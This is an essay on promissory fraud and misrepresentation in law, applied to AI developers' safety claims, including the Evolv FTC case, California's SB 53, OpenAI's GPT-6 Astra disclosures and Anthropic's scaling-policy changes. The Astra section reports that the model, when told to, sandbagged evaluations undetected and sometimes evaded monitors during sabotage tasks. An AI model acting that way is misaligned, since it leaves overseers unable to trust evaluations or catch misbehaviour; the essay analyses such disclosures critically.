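The English Court of Appeal settled this in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors had issued a circular inviting people to lend it money, saying the loan would pay for building improvements, horses and vans, and developing the supply of fish. In fact they needed the money to pay pressing debts. Edgington lent money to the company and lost money as a result.

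The directors argued that they had only stated an intention, and that nobody is liable merely for failing to carry out an intention. Lord Justice Cotton agreed that they had stated an intention, but held that this was also a statement of fact. Lord Justice Bowen admitted that it is very difficult to prove what someone was thinking, but said that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

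Cotton believed that the directors expected the company to do well and repay the loan, since they had lent it their own money. They were liable anyway, because they had lied about what they would do with Edgington's money. Edgington also wrongly thought that the loan was secured on the company's property, and he would not have lent otherwise. The judges held that his mistake did not matter as long as the lie was one of his reasons for lending.

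His other complaints failed. Bowen agreed that the circular wrongly implied that one mortgage was repayable only by instalments and that no other mortgage existed. But Edgington had not proved that the directors were dishonest about either, as a claim in deceit requires.

### What a claimant must prove

The directors had described their plans, but American lawyers apply the same reasoning to promises. *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (Ayres and Klass, 2006) quotes section 530 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), which says that a promise implies an intention to perform, so a promise made without that intention can be deceit. Lawyers therefore don't need to decide whether a lying promisor asserts something false, as Marsili thinks, or only implies it, as Austin thought.

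In California, the court in *Behnke v. State Farm* (2011) listed what a claimant must prove in a case of promissory fraud:

- The defendant made a promise about something material without any intention of performing it.
- He already intended not to perform when he made it.
- He meant to deceive the claimant or induce her to enter a transaction.
- She reasonably relied on the promise.
- He did not perform.
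- She suffered damage as a result.

Kant's borrower satisfies the whole list if, as Searle held, nobody can intend what he knows to be impossible. Rufus does not, because he meant to pay when he promised. In *Kett v. Graeser*, another Californian case, buyers of land claimed that the sellers had also made an oral promise to get them to buy. The court explained that the buyers had no case in fraud if the sellers had meant to keep the promise when they made it. By contrast, someone suing on the contract need only prove that the other side made a promise and broke it.

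Liam lied but paid, so the lender has no loss for a court to compensate. He may still have wronged her, but a civil claim for deceit is a claim for compensation. Criminal law isn't limited to compensating losses. The Supreme Court of California held in *People v. Ashley* (1954) that a promise made with the intention of not performing it can be a criminal false pretence. Ayres and Klass (2004), in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, also cite a federal case in which the defendant argued that he had not yet breached the contract, and the court held that this was no defence.

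A claim for fraud does not require a binding promise either. An earlier American Restatement, from 1932, assumed that it did, but under section 530 a claimant can sue whether or not the promise is enforceable as a contract. So even if a court held that Kant's borrower had no obligation to repay, because repayment was impossible, it could still hold him liable for pretending that he would. This closely matches the moral view that his lie wrongs the lender whether or not his promise binds him.

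### Why a broken promise does not prove a lie

Suppose a bank lends to a hundred people. Five never intend to repay, and don't. Another ten intend to repay when they borrow, but lose their jobs or change their minds and don't repay either. Only five of the fifteen who didn't repay lied. Non-payment raises the chance that a borrower lied from 5% to 33%, so it is evidence of a lie but not proof.

California courts treat nonperformance in much the same way. In *Las Palmas Associates v. Las Palmas Center Associates* (1991), the California Court of Appeal said that claimants rarely have direct evidence of fraudulent intent, so a defendant's failure to act promptly on a pledge is some evidence of it. But the court required "something more than nonperformance", a rule it took from *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985). In that case, a company director sued in contract, estoppel and fraud over a single unpaid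 finder's fee. A claimant who can prove only nonperformance "will never reach a jury", according to a decision quoted in California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1902. False Promise*. She also cannot avoid the rule merely by alleging that the defendant never meant to perform. She must allege facts that suggest it, according to *The promise is the lie*, a Daily Journal guide for litigators.

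Ayres and Klass describe what those facts might be. The promisor may have defaulted soon after promising, though nothing had changed, or made no preparations to perform. She may have known from the start that she would be unable to perform, or have broken similar promises without explanation. Some evidence is ambiguous. A builder who does a week's work and vanishes may have meant to finish, or may have worked just long enough to stop the customer from suing.

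### What promisors say about themselves

In their book *Insincere Promises* (2005) and the two articles, Ayres and Klass argue that courts are wrong to assume that everyone who makes a promise represents that she intends to perform it. They would make this assumption a default that the parties' words or the context could override. For example, someone who pays a non-refundable deposit to her second-choice law school while waiting to hear from her first choice does not mislead anyone, because it is well known that applicants do this.

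They would not let a promisor under an enforceable contract disclaim the weaker representation that she does not intend *not* to perform. A promisor makes this representation truthfully if she will perform only on some condition, or if she means either to perform or to pay damages. The same is true of the sister who had not decided about her brother's party.

The distinction leads Ayres and Klass to a case of fraud without breach. Leona agrees with Donald that within a year she will either buy his land for $100,000 or pay him $5,000. Donald knows that she may not buy, but not that she has already decided not to and only wants to keep the land from a rival who plans to build a shopping mall there. At the end of the year she pays the $5,000, as agreed. Ayres and Klass think that she has defrauded Donald, who charged less because he thought she might buy, and who may have lost his chance to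 sell to the rival. Liam's lender, by contrast, got everything she had hoped for. The example is persuasive only if someone who buys an option represents that she might use it. Donald could have asked about Leona's plans, and buyers do not normally have to volunteer their motives.

Ayres and Klass also defend fraud claims over many unenforceable promises, depending on why they are unenforceable. In one case, an insurance company offered its agents a yearly bonus but reserved the right to withhold it. The judges held that the offer did not bind the company, though they thought it came close to fraud. Ayres and Klass would hold the company liable for fraud if it had never meant to pay anyone. Likewise, a promisor who adds that her promise is not legally enforceable opts out of liability for breach, but she still represents that she intends to perform.

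They make exceptions for politicians and for a hostage negotiator who makes false promises to a kidnapper. The exception for politicians rests on policy. In their view, a candidate who lies about her plans acts wrongly, but the threat of a lawsuit might deter her from using her own judgment in office.

### From intention to probability

Their most disputed proposal is that courts should read a promise as representing that performance is at least 50% likely, unless the evidence suggests otherwise. They propose this because they think a promisee cares about the promisor's intention only as an indication of whether she will perform. Context could change the figure, since an opium smoker who says she intends to quit inspires less confidence than a dutiful flatmate who says she intends to do the dishes.

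This would make Marsili's mechanic a liar, since he is almost certain that he will fail. It would also apply to Henry, who was never likely to pay but had good reason to think that he would. Ayres and Klass would not call Henry's promise fraud, because fraud requires that the promisor knew of the misrepresentation or was reckless about it. They would still count it as a misrepresentation, and Henry might have to cover the lender's costs of relying on him.

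Bagchi (2008), in *The Accidental Promise*, objects that Ayres and Klass have all but abandoned the role of intention, which matters greatly in the moral practice of promising. She thinks the courts' supposed errors reflect the legal doctrine's origins in that practice. She also points out that Ayres and Klass themselves require a bad intention for the *crime* of false promise.

The case of Liam's aunt, who secretly made sure that the lender would be paid, supports Bagchi. If intentions mattered only as a guide to the chance of payment, Liam's lie would not have misled the lender about anything important.

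*A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass, 2009) discusses an Alabama case in which the owner of a building told a tenant that she intended to buy the lot next door for parking. She did not say that she would buy it only if she found a tenant for another building she planned to put there, and the court upheld a finding of fraud. Yet every intention has unspoken conditions. For example, nobody would have expected her to buy the lot if a flood had destroyed it.

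Klass's explanation is that she treated finding a tenant as an open question in her planning, whereas people who form an intention normally take it for granted that there will be no flood. Someone who leaves a question open can plan for not performing, and has less reason to prepare to perform or to settle details in ways that suit the promisee. A promisee who knows the promisor's intentions therefore learns more than the odds of performance. This explains why a promisee who must work with the promisor would care about her intentions, but not why Liam's lender would care about Liam's, since she had only to wait for her money.

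### Ability, recklessness and carelessness

Suppose a mechanic tells a customer, "I have a replacement engine in the storeroom, and I promise to fit it by Friday," but there is no engine. The first half of the sentence states something about his present ability, and the second implies something about his intention. The table shows how courts would treat each half if they judged the promise by his intention alone.

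| What the mechanic knew | His statement about the engine | His promise to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| He knew that the storeroom was empty | Deceit | Promissory fraud, if nobody can intend what he knows he cannot do |
| He had not looked and did not care | Deceit, because he was reckless | At most a breach, if he meant to fit any engine he found |
| He had misread a label | Careless, but not deceit | At most a breach |
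| A thief had taken the engine an hour before | An honest mistake | At most a breach |

Recklessness counts as dishonesty in the tort of deceit. In *Edgington*, Bowen said that the directors had misstated their purpose "so recklessly as to be fraudulent", but would not say that they had done so knowingly. Carelessness is not enough, though American law has a separate claim for misrepresentations that are not fraudulent. When Ayres and Klass wrote, courts had not extended that claim to promises, reasoning that nobody can be mistaken about her own intention.

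People usually know what they intend without checking, but they often have to check what they can do. Ayres and Klass reply that promisors can still make mistakes. An agent may misunderstand what her employer intends, a promisor may misunderstand what she has promised, and anyone can misjudge her chances. If the mechanic hadn't looked in the storeroom and had said only "I promise to fit a new engine by Friday", he would have misled the customer just as recklessly. It is hard to see why leaving out the first half of his sentence should protect him from a claim for deceit.

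### Undoing the bargain and punishing the lie

When Rufus refuses to pay, the lender can claim the £1,100 he promised. She normally can't claim more just because he refused on purpose. *Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936) describes a partial exception, in which judges seem to worry less about uncertainty in a claimant's lost profits if the breach was "wilful".

A lender who proves fraud has more options than one who proves only breach. She can usually undo the bargain, which is a fitting remedy because she agreed to it on false information. If she learns in June that Liam plans to disappear in December, she need not wait until he fails to pay. She may also get punitive damages, which courts rarely award for breach.

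Ayres and Klass would set punitive damages at the liar's gain divided by the probability that a victim successfully enforces her rights. If a swindler gains £1,000 from each lie and one victim in ten succeeds, that victim should receive £10,000, so that on average he gains nothing by lying. They concede that juries may struggle to estimate the probability. Their formula suggests that the heavier penalty for fraud need not mean that lying is morally worse than breaking a promise, because many victims never discover a lie or cannot prove it, whereas the lender knows that Rufus has refused to pay her.

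They would also let a claimant recover for both wrongs, but count her reliance losses only once. If a borrower lied and then refused to pay although he could have, the lender would get £1,030 for the fraud and another £70 for the breach. She would get only the £1,030 from Kant's borrower if his promise never bound him.

A plaintiff can recover more money for fraud than for breach, so a defendant can lose more by arguing that he never meant his promise. Ayres and Klass describe a case in which a woman sued over a bonus scheme that her employer had promised her. The defendant testified that he had never intended to commit to setting it up. Judge Richard Posner thought it more plausible that he had intended to and had changed his mind because he was dissatisfied with his marketing staff. But Posner held that the jury could believe the defendant's testimony and find him liable for fraud. If Posner's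 guess was right, the defendant had only broken a promise, but he lost the fraud claim because he denied having meant it.

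## Claims about what a safeguard can do

When organisations describe their safeguards, the measures meant to prevent a system from causing or enabling harm, they often mix claims about the present with promises about the future, like the mechanic with the empty storeroom. Suppose a company sells a chatbot and adds a filter so that it won't help anyone make a weapon. The company might publish any of these sentences:

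- "Our filter blocks requests for help with weapons."
- "We will keep the filter running."
- "Nobody will make a weapon with our chatbot's help."

A statement about a safeguard can be a claim of fact, a promise of conduct, or a guarantee, like Holmes's example of a promise that it will rain tomorrow.

| What happens | "Our filter blocks requests" | "We will keep it running" | "Nobody will make a weapon" |
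|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses a request, and the user makes a weapon | False | Kept | Broken |
| The filter misses a request, but the user gives up | False | Kept | Kept |
| The company switches off a working filter, and nobody asks about weapons | True when published | Broken | Kept |

In the second row, the company has misled a school, even though it has kept its promise and nobody has come to harm. The school may have bought the chatbot, or let pupils use it unsupervised, because it believed the claim about the filter.

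A claim of fact can also be true but misleading. "Our filter checks every request" is true even if the filter misses half of the dangerous ones, but most readers would assume it catches nearly all.

The company can normally keep the promise of conduct, because it decides whether the filter runs. It could also keep the guarantee that nobody makes a weapon with the chatbot's help, even though it does not control what users try, by shutting the chatbot down. If it says that it cannot guarantee safety, it may mean only that it cannot do so while selling the product, which is unwillingness rather than inability on Vranas's test. A company that has let people download the chatbot and run their own copies does not have this option, because it cannot get the copies back.

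Holmes's promisor can also pay for the risk he takes on. A company that guarantees nobody will die can't compensate the dead, and might go bankrupt before compensating their families. Readers mainly learn from such a guarantee that the company thinks the harm is very unlikely. If the company has no good evidence for that, it misrepresents the chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens.

### A thousand tests without a failure

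Suppose the company tests the filter with 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filter blocks them all. If each request independently has the same probability *p* of getting through, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a safeguard has no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. At any higher rate, 1,000 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate bound.

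At a failure rate of 0.3%, a million similar attempts would produce about 3,000 failures. The real number may be much lower, but the tests cannot show that it is. A filter that lets through 1 request in 1,000 would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. To show with 95% confidence that its filter lets through no more than one request in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

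A company that writes "We found no failures in 1,000 trials" is being honest, because it reports what it knows and lets readers draw their own conclusions. If it writes "Our filter prevents misuse", it claims more than its evidence supports, even if the filter never fails. Marie, the mechanic who promised a repair without opening the bonnet, would likewise have claimed more than she knew even if she had turned out to be able to do it.

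The company might reply that "prevents" seldom means "always prevents". People say that seat belts prevent deaths, even though they know that some drivers who wear them still die. But they also know roughly how much seat belts help. Readers don't know this about a new filter, so the company has to supply the figures.

Even the figure of 3 in 1,000 can be wrong, because it applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. If the company's staff made up the test requests, the figure covers only requests like theirs. Someone determined to make a weapon will look for requests that the filter misses, so the filter may fail against that person far more often than 3 times in 1,000.

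The trials must also be independent. If the staff wrote ten requests and reworded each a hundred times, and every rewording got the same result as the original, they effectively ran ten trials. The upper bound after ten clean trials is 26%.

Finally, the company must report all of its tests. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the company runs five batches of 1,000 trials, there is about a 90% chance that at least one batch will have no failures. If the company publishes only that batch, its claim of "no failures in 1,000 trials" is true but dishonest.

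### Evolv's weapons scanners

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv, whose Express scanners check people for weapons as they walk through. More than 800 schools used the scanners. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, according to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

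According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that higher settings caused the false alarms. If so, Evolv might have been able to find one setting that caught most weapons and another that ignored most laptops, but a school needed a single setting that did both. Anna's two promises for the same evening conflict in a similar way, because she could have kept either one but not both.

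Ferguson describes a second charge, about Evolv's evidence. The company had advertised a report by a sports security centre as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report. If so, a buyer who read the report would have seen only selected findings.

Even a product's name can mislead. In its complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC said that calling Express a "weapons detection" system instead of a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detected only metal.

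Evolv settled, and a judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), so no court decided whether they were true. However, the BBC reported that its own investigations had shown Evolv's claims to be false.

Under the order, Evolv may make claims about how well its products work only if the claims are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Making a claim without such evidence would therefore violate the order, even if the claim later proved true. The order separately lists claims about detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items, and doing both.

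Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before signing, had bought at least 15 of them, or had bought more after using them for a while. This was probably because many of these schools had seen how the scanners worked or had looked into them more closely.

The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could make Evolv offer cancellation. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the settlement, but Ferguson reports that she thought the FTC lacked that power in this kind of case. He replied that a material misrepresentation makes a contract voidable, and that the order only stopped Evolv from enforcing such contracts in future. Schools that cancelled did not get back what they had already paid,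 so they received less than a defrauded lender who undoes the whole bargain.

The FTC did not accuse Evolv of breaking its contracts. The case would have been the same even if Evolv had delivered every scanner on time and serviced it perfectly.

### Two separate duties in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies a similar distinction to AI developers. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models count as large if they and their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

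California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has separate rules on breaking a commitment and misrepresenting it. Subdivision (a) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Subdivision (e) forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

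Suppose a large developer's framework says that outside experts will test every model before release. It could violate either duty without violating the other:

- If it skips the tests and says so, it fails to comply but does not mislead anyone.
- If it runs the tests and conceals that they found a serious danger, it may have complied with this part of the framework, but it makes a misleading statement.
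- If a contractor fakes the tests and the developer, with good reason to trust him, announces that they took place, its statement is false and it has not complied. But it has not violated the ban on false statements.

The third result follows from an exception for statements "made in good faith" that were also "reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so a careless claim is not protected even if the developer honestly believes it. This makes the ban stricter than the tort of deceit, which requires more than carelessness.

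The exception applies only to subdivision (e). These provisions don't excuse a developer for failing to follow its framework, even if it honestly did its best or was unable to comply. A developer whose framework said that its safeguards *will prevent* a certain harm might therefore violate the law through bad luck. This gives developers a reason to describe in their frameworks what they will do instead of what will happen.

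Large developers can also change their commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's consent, whereas only a promisee can release a promisor. So SB 53 holds developers to their current frameworks without giving the public the control a promisee would have over changes.

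SB 53 defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for lonely teenagers would probably fall outside SB 53's ban, although the FTC might still pursue it.

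Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of either duty. That maximum is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Smaller frontier developers must not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but this section sets no penalty for doing so.

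Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private individuals cannot sue over noncompliance. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case under it by early October, so the meaning of "reasonable under the circumstances" is probably still untested.

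One objection to the ban, raised on the LessWrong page *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that it gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. They can avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but they have less freedom when they release a model, because large developers must then publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Still, the law could make companies' voluntary statements rarer as well as more accurate.

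In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about who may check developers' claims, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law will have to register, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. These rules address the kind of problem alleged in the Evolv case, but they do not require any developer to be audited.

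### What OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after concluding that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers.

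OpenAI's phrase "would remain limited" could be a promise about its own conduct or a guarantee about the outcome. OpenAI can keep a promise not to give anyone else access by controlling its own accounts. A guarantee that nobody else would manage to use those capabilities also depends on how well its safeguards withstand attack. A worried hospital would naturally prefer the guarantee.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) consists mostly of claims of fact. One is that Astra is "significantly more robust" than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI bases this claim on internal and external testing. Some of the tests checked that jailbreaks found earlier no longer worked, which shows that OpenAI has fixed known failures but gives little evidence about unknown ones. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which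 can reveal unknown failures.

The claim is also only comparative. A safeguard that fails half as often as its predecessor could still fail often. For instance, OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The overview does not give the number of flags for either model, so readers cannot tell from it how often Astra misbehaved.

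OpenAI also states that it has added monitoring for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, such as a web browser. OpenAI is describing its current practice and does not expressly promise to continue it. If OpenAI quietly stopped next year, it might not break a promise, but customers who still relied on the monitoring could complain under Scanlon's principle of loss prevention that OpenAI should have warned them.

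OpenAI adds to its statement about monitoring that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Without that addition, readers might assume that the monitors would catch a misbehaving model. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

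This disclosure is valuable because without it the statement about monitoring would still have been true, but much more misleading. It also affects the weight of the other evidence, because if Astra is better at avoiding detection, a fall in the number of flags could mean that it misbehaves less, that the monitors miss more, or both. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the first explanation, but the flags alone are not enough to tell.

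OpenAI was less careful in its advertising. The Filipino version of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world. "Aligned" roughly means behaving as its developers and users intend. The safety overview compares Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models, so it cannot show that Astra is better aligned than every other company's models. Readers may discount a superlative in an advertisement, but this one is a claim about safety, and few of them could check it.

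Even careful claims of fact can turn out to be wrong. OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluations incorrectly. It recorded the correction on 22 September in the change log of Astra's system card (its detailed safety report). If the error was honest, OpenAI was in the position of Tom, the mechanic who inspected the engine properly but missed a hidden crack. Once OpenAI knew about the error, leaving the old figures in place would have been dishonest.

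## Pledges to stop AI development unless safeguards are adequate

An AI developer that cannot guarantee its safeguards will work can instead promise to stop development if they are inadequate. This promise looks easier to keep, because the developer itself decides whether to train and release a model. Anthropic made the best-known pledge of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023). It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and people disagree about whether doing so broke a promise.

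### What Anthropic committed to

The policy sorted models into safety levels, which Anthropic modeled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, on level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security that would make the model hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal. Before releasing it, the company had to have expert testers try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail. Anthropic left the details of level 4 for later, but promised to work out how to test for it before training a level 3 model.

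Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outstripped its ability to meet these requirements. It also pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic said from the start that the policy would change. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, and the change had to appear in the document before taking effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. It could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. But it wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

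The second version, of October 2024, had a wider escape clause, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might lower" its own safeguards, because it would add little to the danger. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

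### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February.

| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general commitment to pause |
| Level 3 safeguards | Required for level 3 models | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Anthropic's own commitments, which it would define level by level | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
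| Safety goals | None separate from the required safeguards | A public "roadmap" of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Publish test results where possible | Publish an overall assessment of risk every three to six months |

The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, still commits the company to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In other situations, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing. That is even weaker than a promise to try, since the company could keep it by considering a pause and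 deciding against it.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reports.

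### Was the pledge impossible to keep?

Some of the safeguards were probably impossible to put in place in time. Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and defends it, in a personal capacity, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says people generally took the policy's higher levels to require protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought the company might well build models dangerous enough to need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. The research organisation RAND, which he cites, judged that the highest level of security was not currently possible for anyone. If RAND was right, Anthropic was unable to provide that security on Vranas's test, however much money it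 was willing to spend.

Anthropic promised to have the safeguards *or* to pause. Someone who promises to return a hired car by Friday or pay for another day can keep that promise even if the car breaks down. Similarly, Anthropic could have kept its pledge without any safeguards by not training the models that needed them.

Karnofsky expected pausing to be "extremely damaging to the company". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. But a company "can't" slow down only in the loose sense that a borrower "can't" repay when he has the money but needs it for something else, since a board can order its staff not to start a training run. Only a test lenient enough to also excuse the Profligate Pal would count this as inability.

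Anthropic might have become unable to survive a pause. But it had promised to plan its finances for one, so if it had failed to do that, it would have been to blame for its own inability, like the father who gambled away his daughter's apartment.

The claim that a pause would do harm is about what Anthropic *should* do. Karnofsky adds that a pause would not have worked as a warning either. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in those circumstances might only have looked alarmist.

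This may be right, but it depends on a forecast of what rivals and governments would do. That forecast also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Even if it is right, Owens's case of the scarce drug suggests that a good reason for breaking a promise does not cancel the promise.

### A commitment that its maker can change

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thinks rigid commitments are dangerous in such a fast-changing field because they can commit a company to actions that turn out to be wrong. He also thinks they can make a company less honest. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a ruinous pause, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them.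 He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

The second version of the policy supports his point about rivals much better than the first, which made an exception only for an extreme emergency. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to British government proposals, the company said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

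Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, is one of the main critics. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a company cannot find out which firm commitments work best by making some and seeing how they go, because commitments made that way were never firm. Earlier cases support him. In Liberman's example, a man who says he will come to the show unless he gets a better offer has not really promised, and the insurance company that reserved the right to withhold its agents' bonus did not have to pay it.

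A third reading, between these two, is that Anthropic promised to follow its policy while it was in force, and to change it only openly and by the announced procedure. That would have protected the public against a secret or hasty breach, but Anthropic could still have changed its mind. Anthropic seems to have kept at least part of this smaller promise, since Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) says the board approved the new version unanimously. However, a reader in 2023 who saw that Anthropic expected mostly incremental changes could reasonably have thought it was promising more.

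### Who was the promisee?

Anthropic called its policy a public commitment, but it is hard to see how the public could be the promisee. Only a promisee can release a promisor, and nobody can ask billions of people for their consent, so Anthropic could never have changed a promise made to the public, even if everyone who understood it agreed that it was a mistake. The policy left changes to the company's board. This makes the pledge look like one of Pufendorf's imperfect promises, which give nobody the right to demand performance.

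Some individuals have a better claim. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not secure their systems against state-backed hackers. He had been asking because he thought Anthropic had already broken a promise not to advance AI capabilities. The employees' assurances come close to meeting Scanlon's Principle F, since they knew he wanted assurance and gave it deliberately.

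It is less clear that they could give it on the company's behalf. A junior researcher who says "we'll definitely pause" may put herself in the wrong without binding her employer. A senior manager who says the same thing to someone deciding whether to take a job there probably binds the company. People who only read the policy online are more like the roofer who overheard Rufus's promise. Anthropic owed them honesty, care and a warning, but not necessarily a pause.

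### Sorting the charges

Critics and defenders of the change often argue about different things, because "Anthropic broke its promise" can refer to several complaints, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Anthropic breached the pledge | Someone held a promise that Anthropic could not revise alone, and Anthropic refused to keep it or went ahead without the safeguards it required |
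| Anthropic misrepresented how firm the pledge was | It let people think the pledge was firmer than its leaders did, knowingly or without taking care |
| Anthropic promised carelessly | It did not properly consider whether it could build the safeguards, or whether it would really pause |
| Anthropic was justified in revising the pledge | Keeping it would have done more harm than good |

It is difficult to prove that Anthropic breached its commitment. Karnofsky does not think the company has yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, and Mowshowitz says the day when it would have violated the old policy might never come. Anthropic loosened some requirements as the time to meet them approached. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to work out tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, it decided that they did not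 have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. These changes were revisions rather than violations, but a company has little need to breach a standard if it can lower that standard shortly before having to meet it.

A party can breach a promise by announcing that it will not keep it, and if the promise is a contract, the other party can sue before performance is due. But this applies to Anthropic's pledge only if the pledge was a promise that Anthropic could not revise on its own.

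The critics mostly do not want Anthropic to keep the pledge. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right, although he also thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models for other reasons. Mowshowitz says that if pausing makes no sense, almost nobody wants the company to pause just because it said it would. For Owens, one mark of an obligation is that it makes sense to do the thing simply because one is obliged to, so this is some evidence that there was no binding promise to pause. Yet both men think Anthropic should answer for breaking its word even if it was right to break it, which is what Owens would expect of a real promise that something else outweighs.

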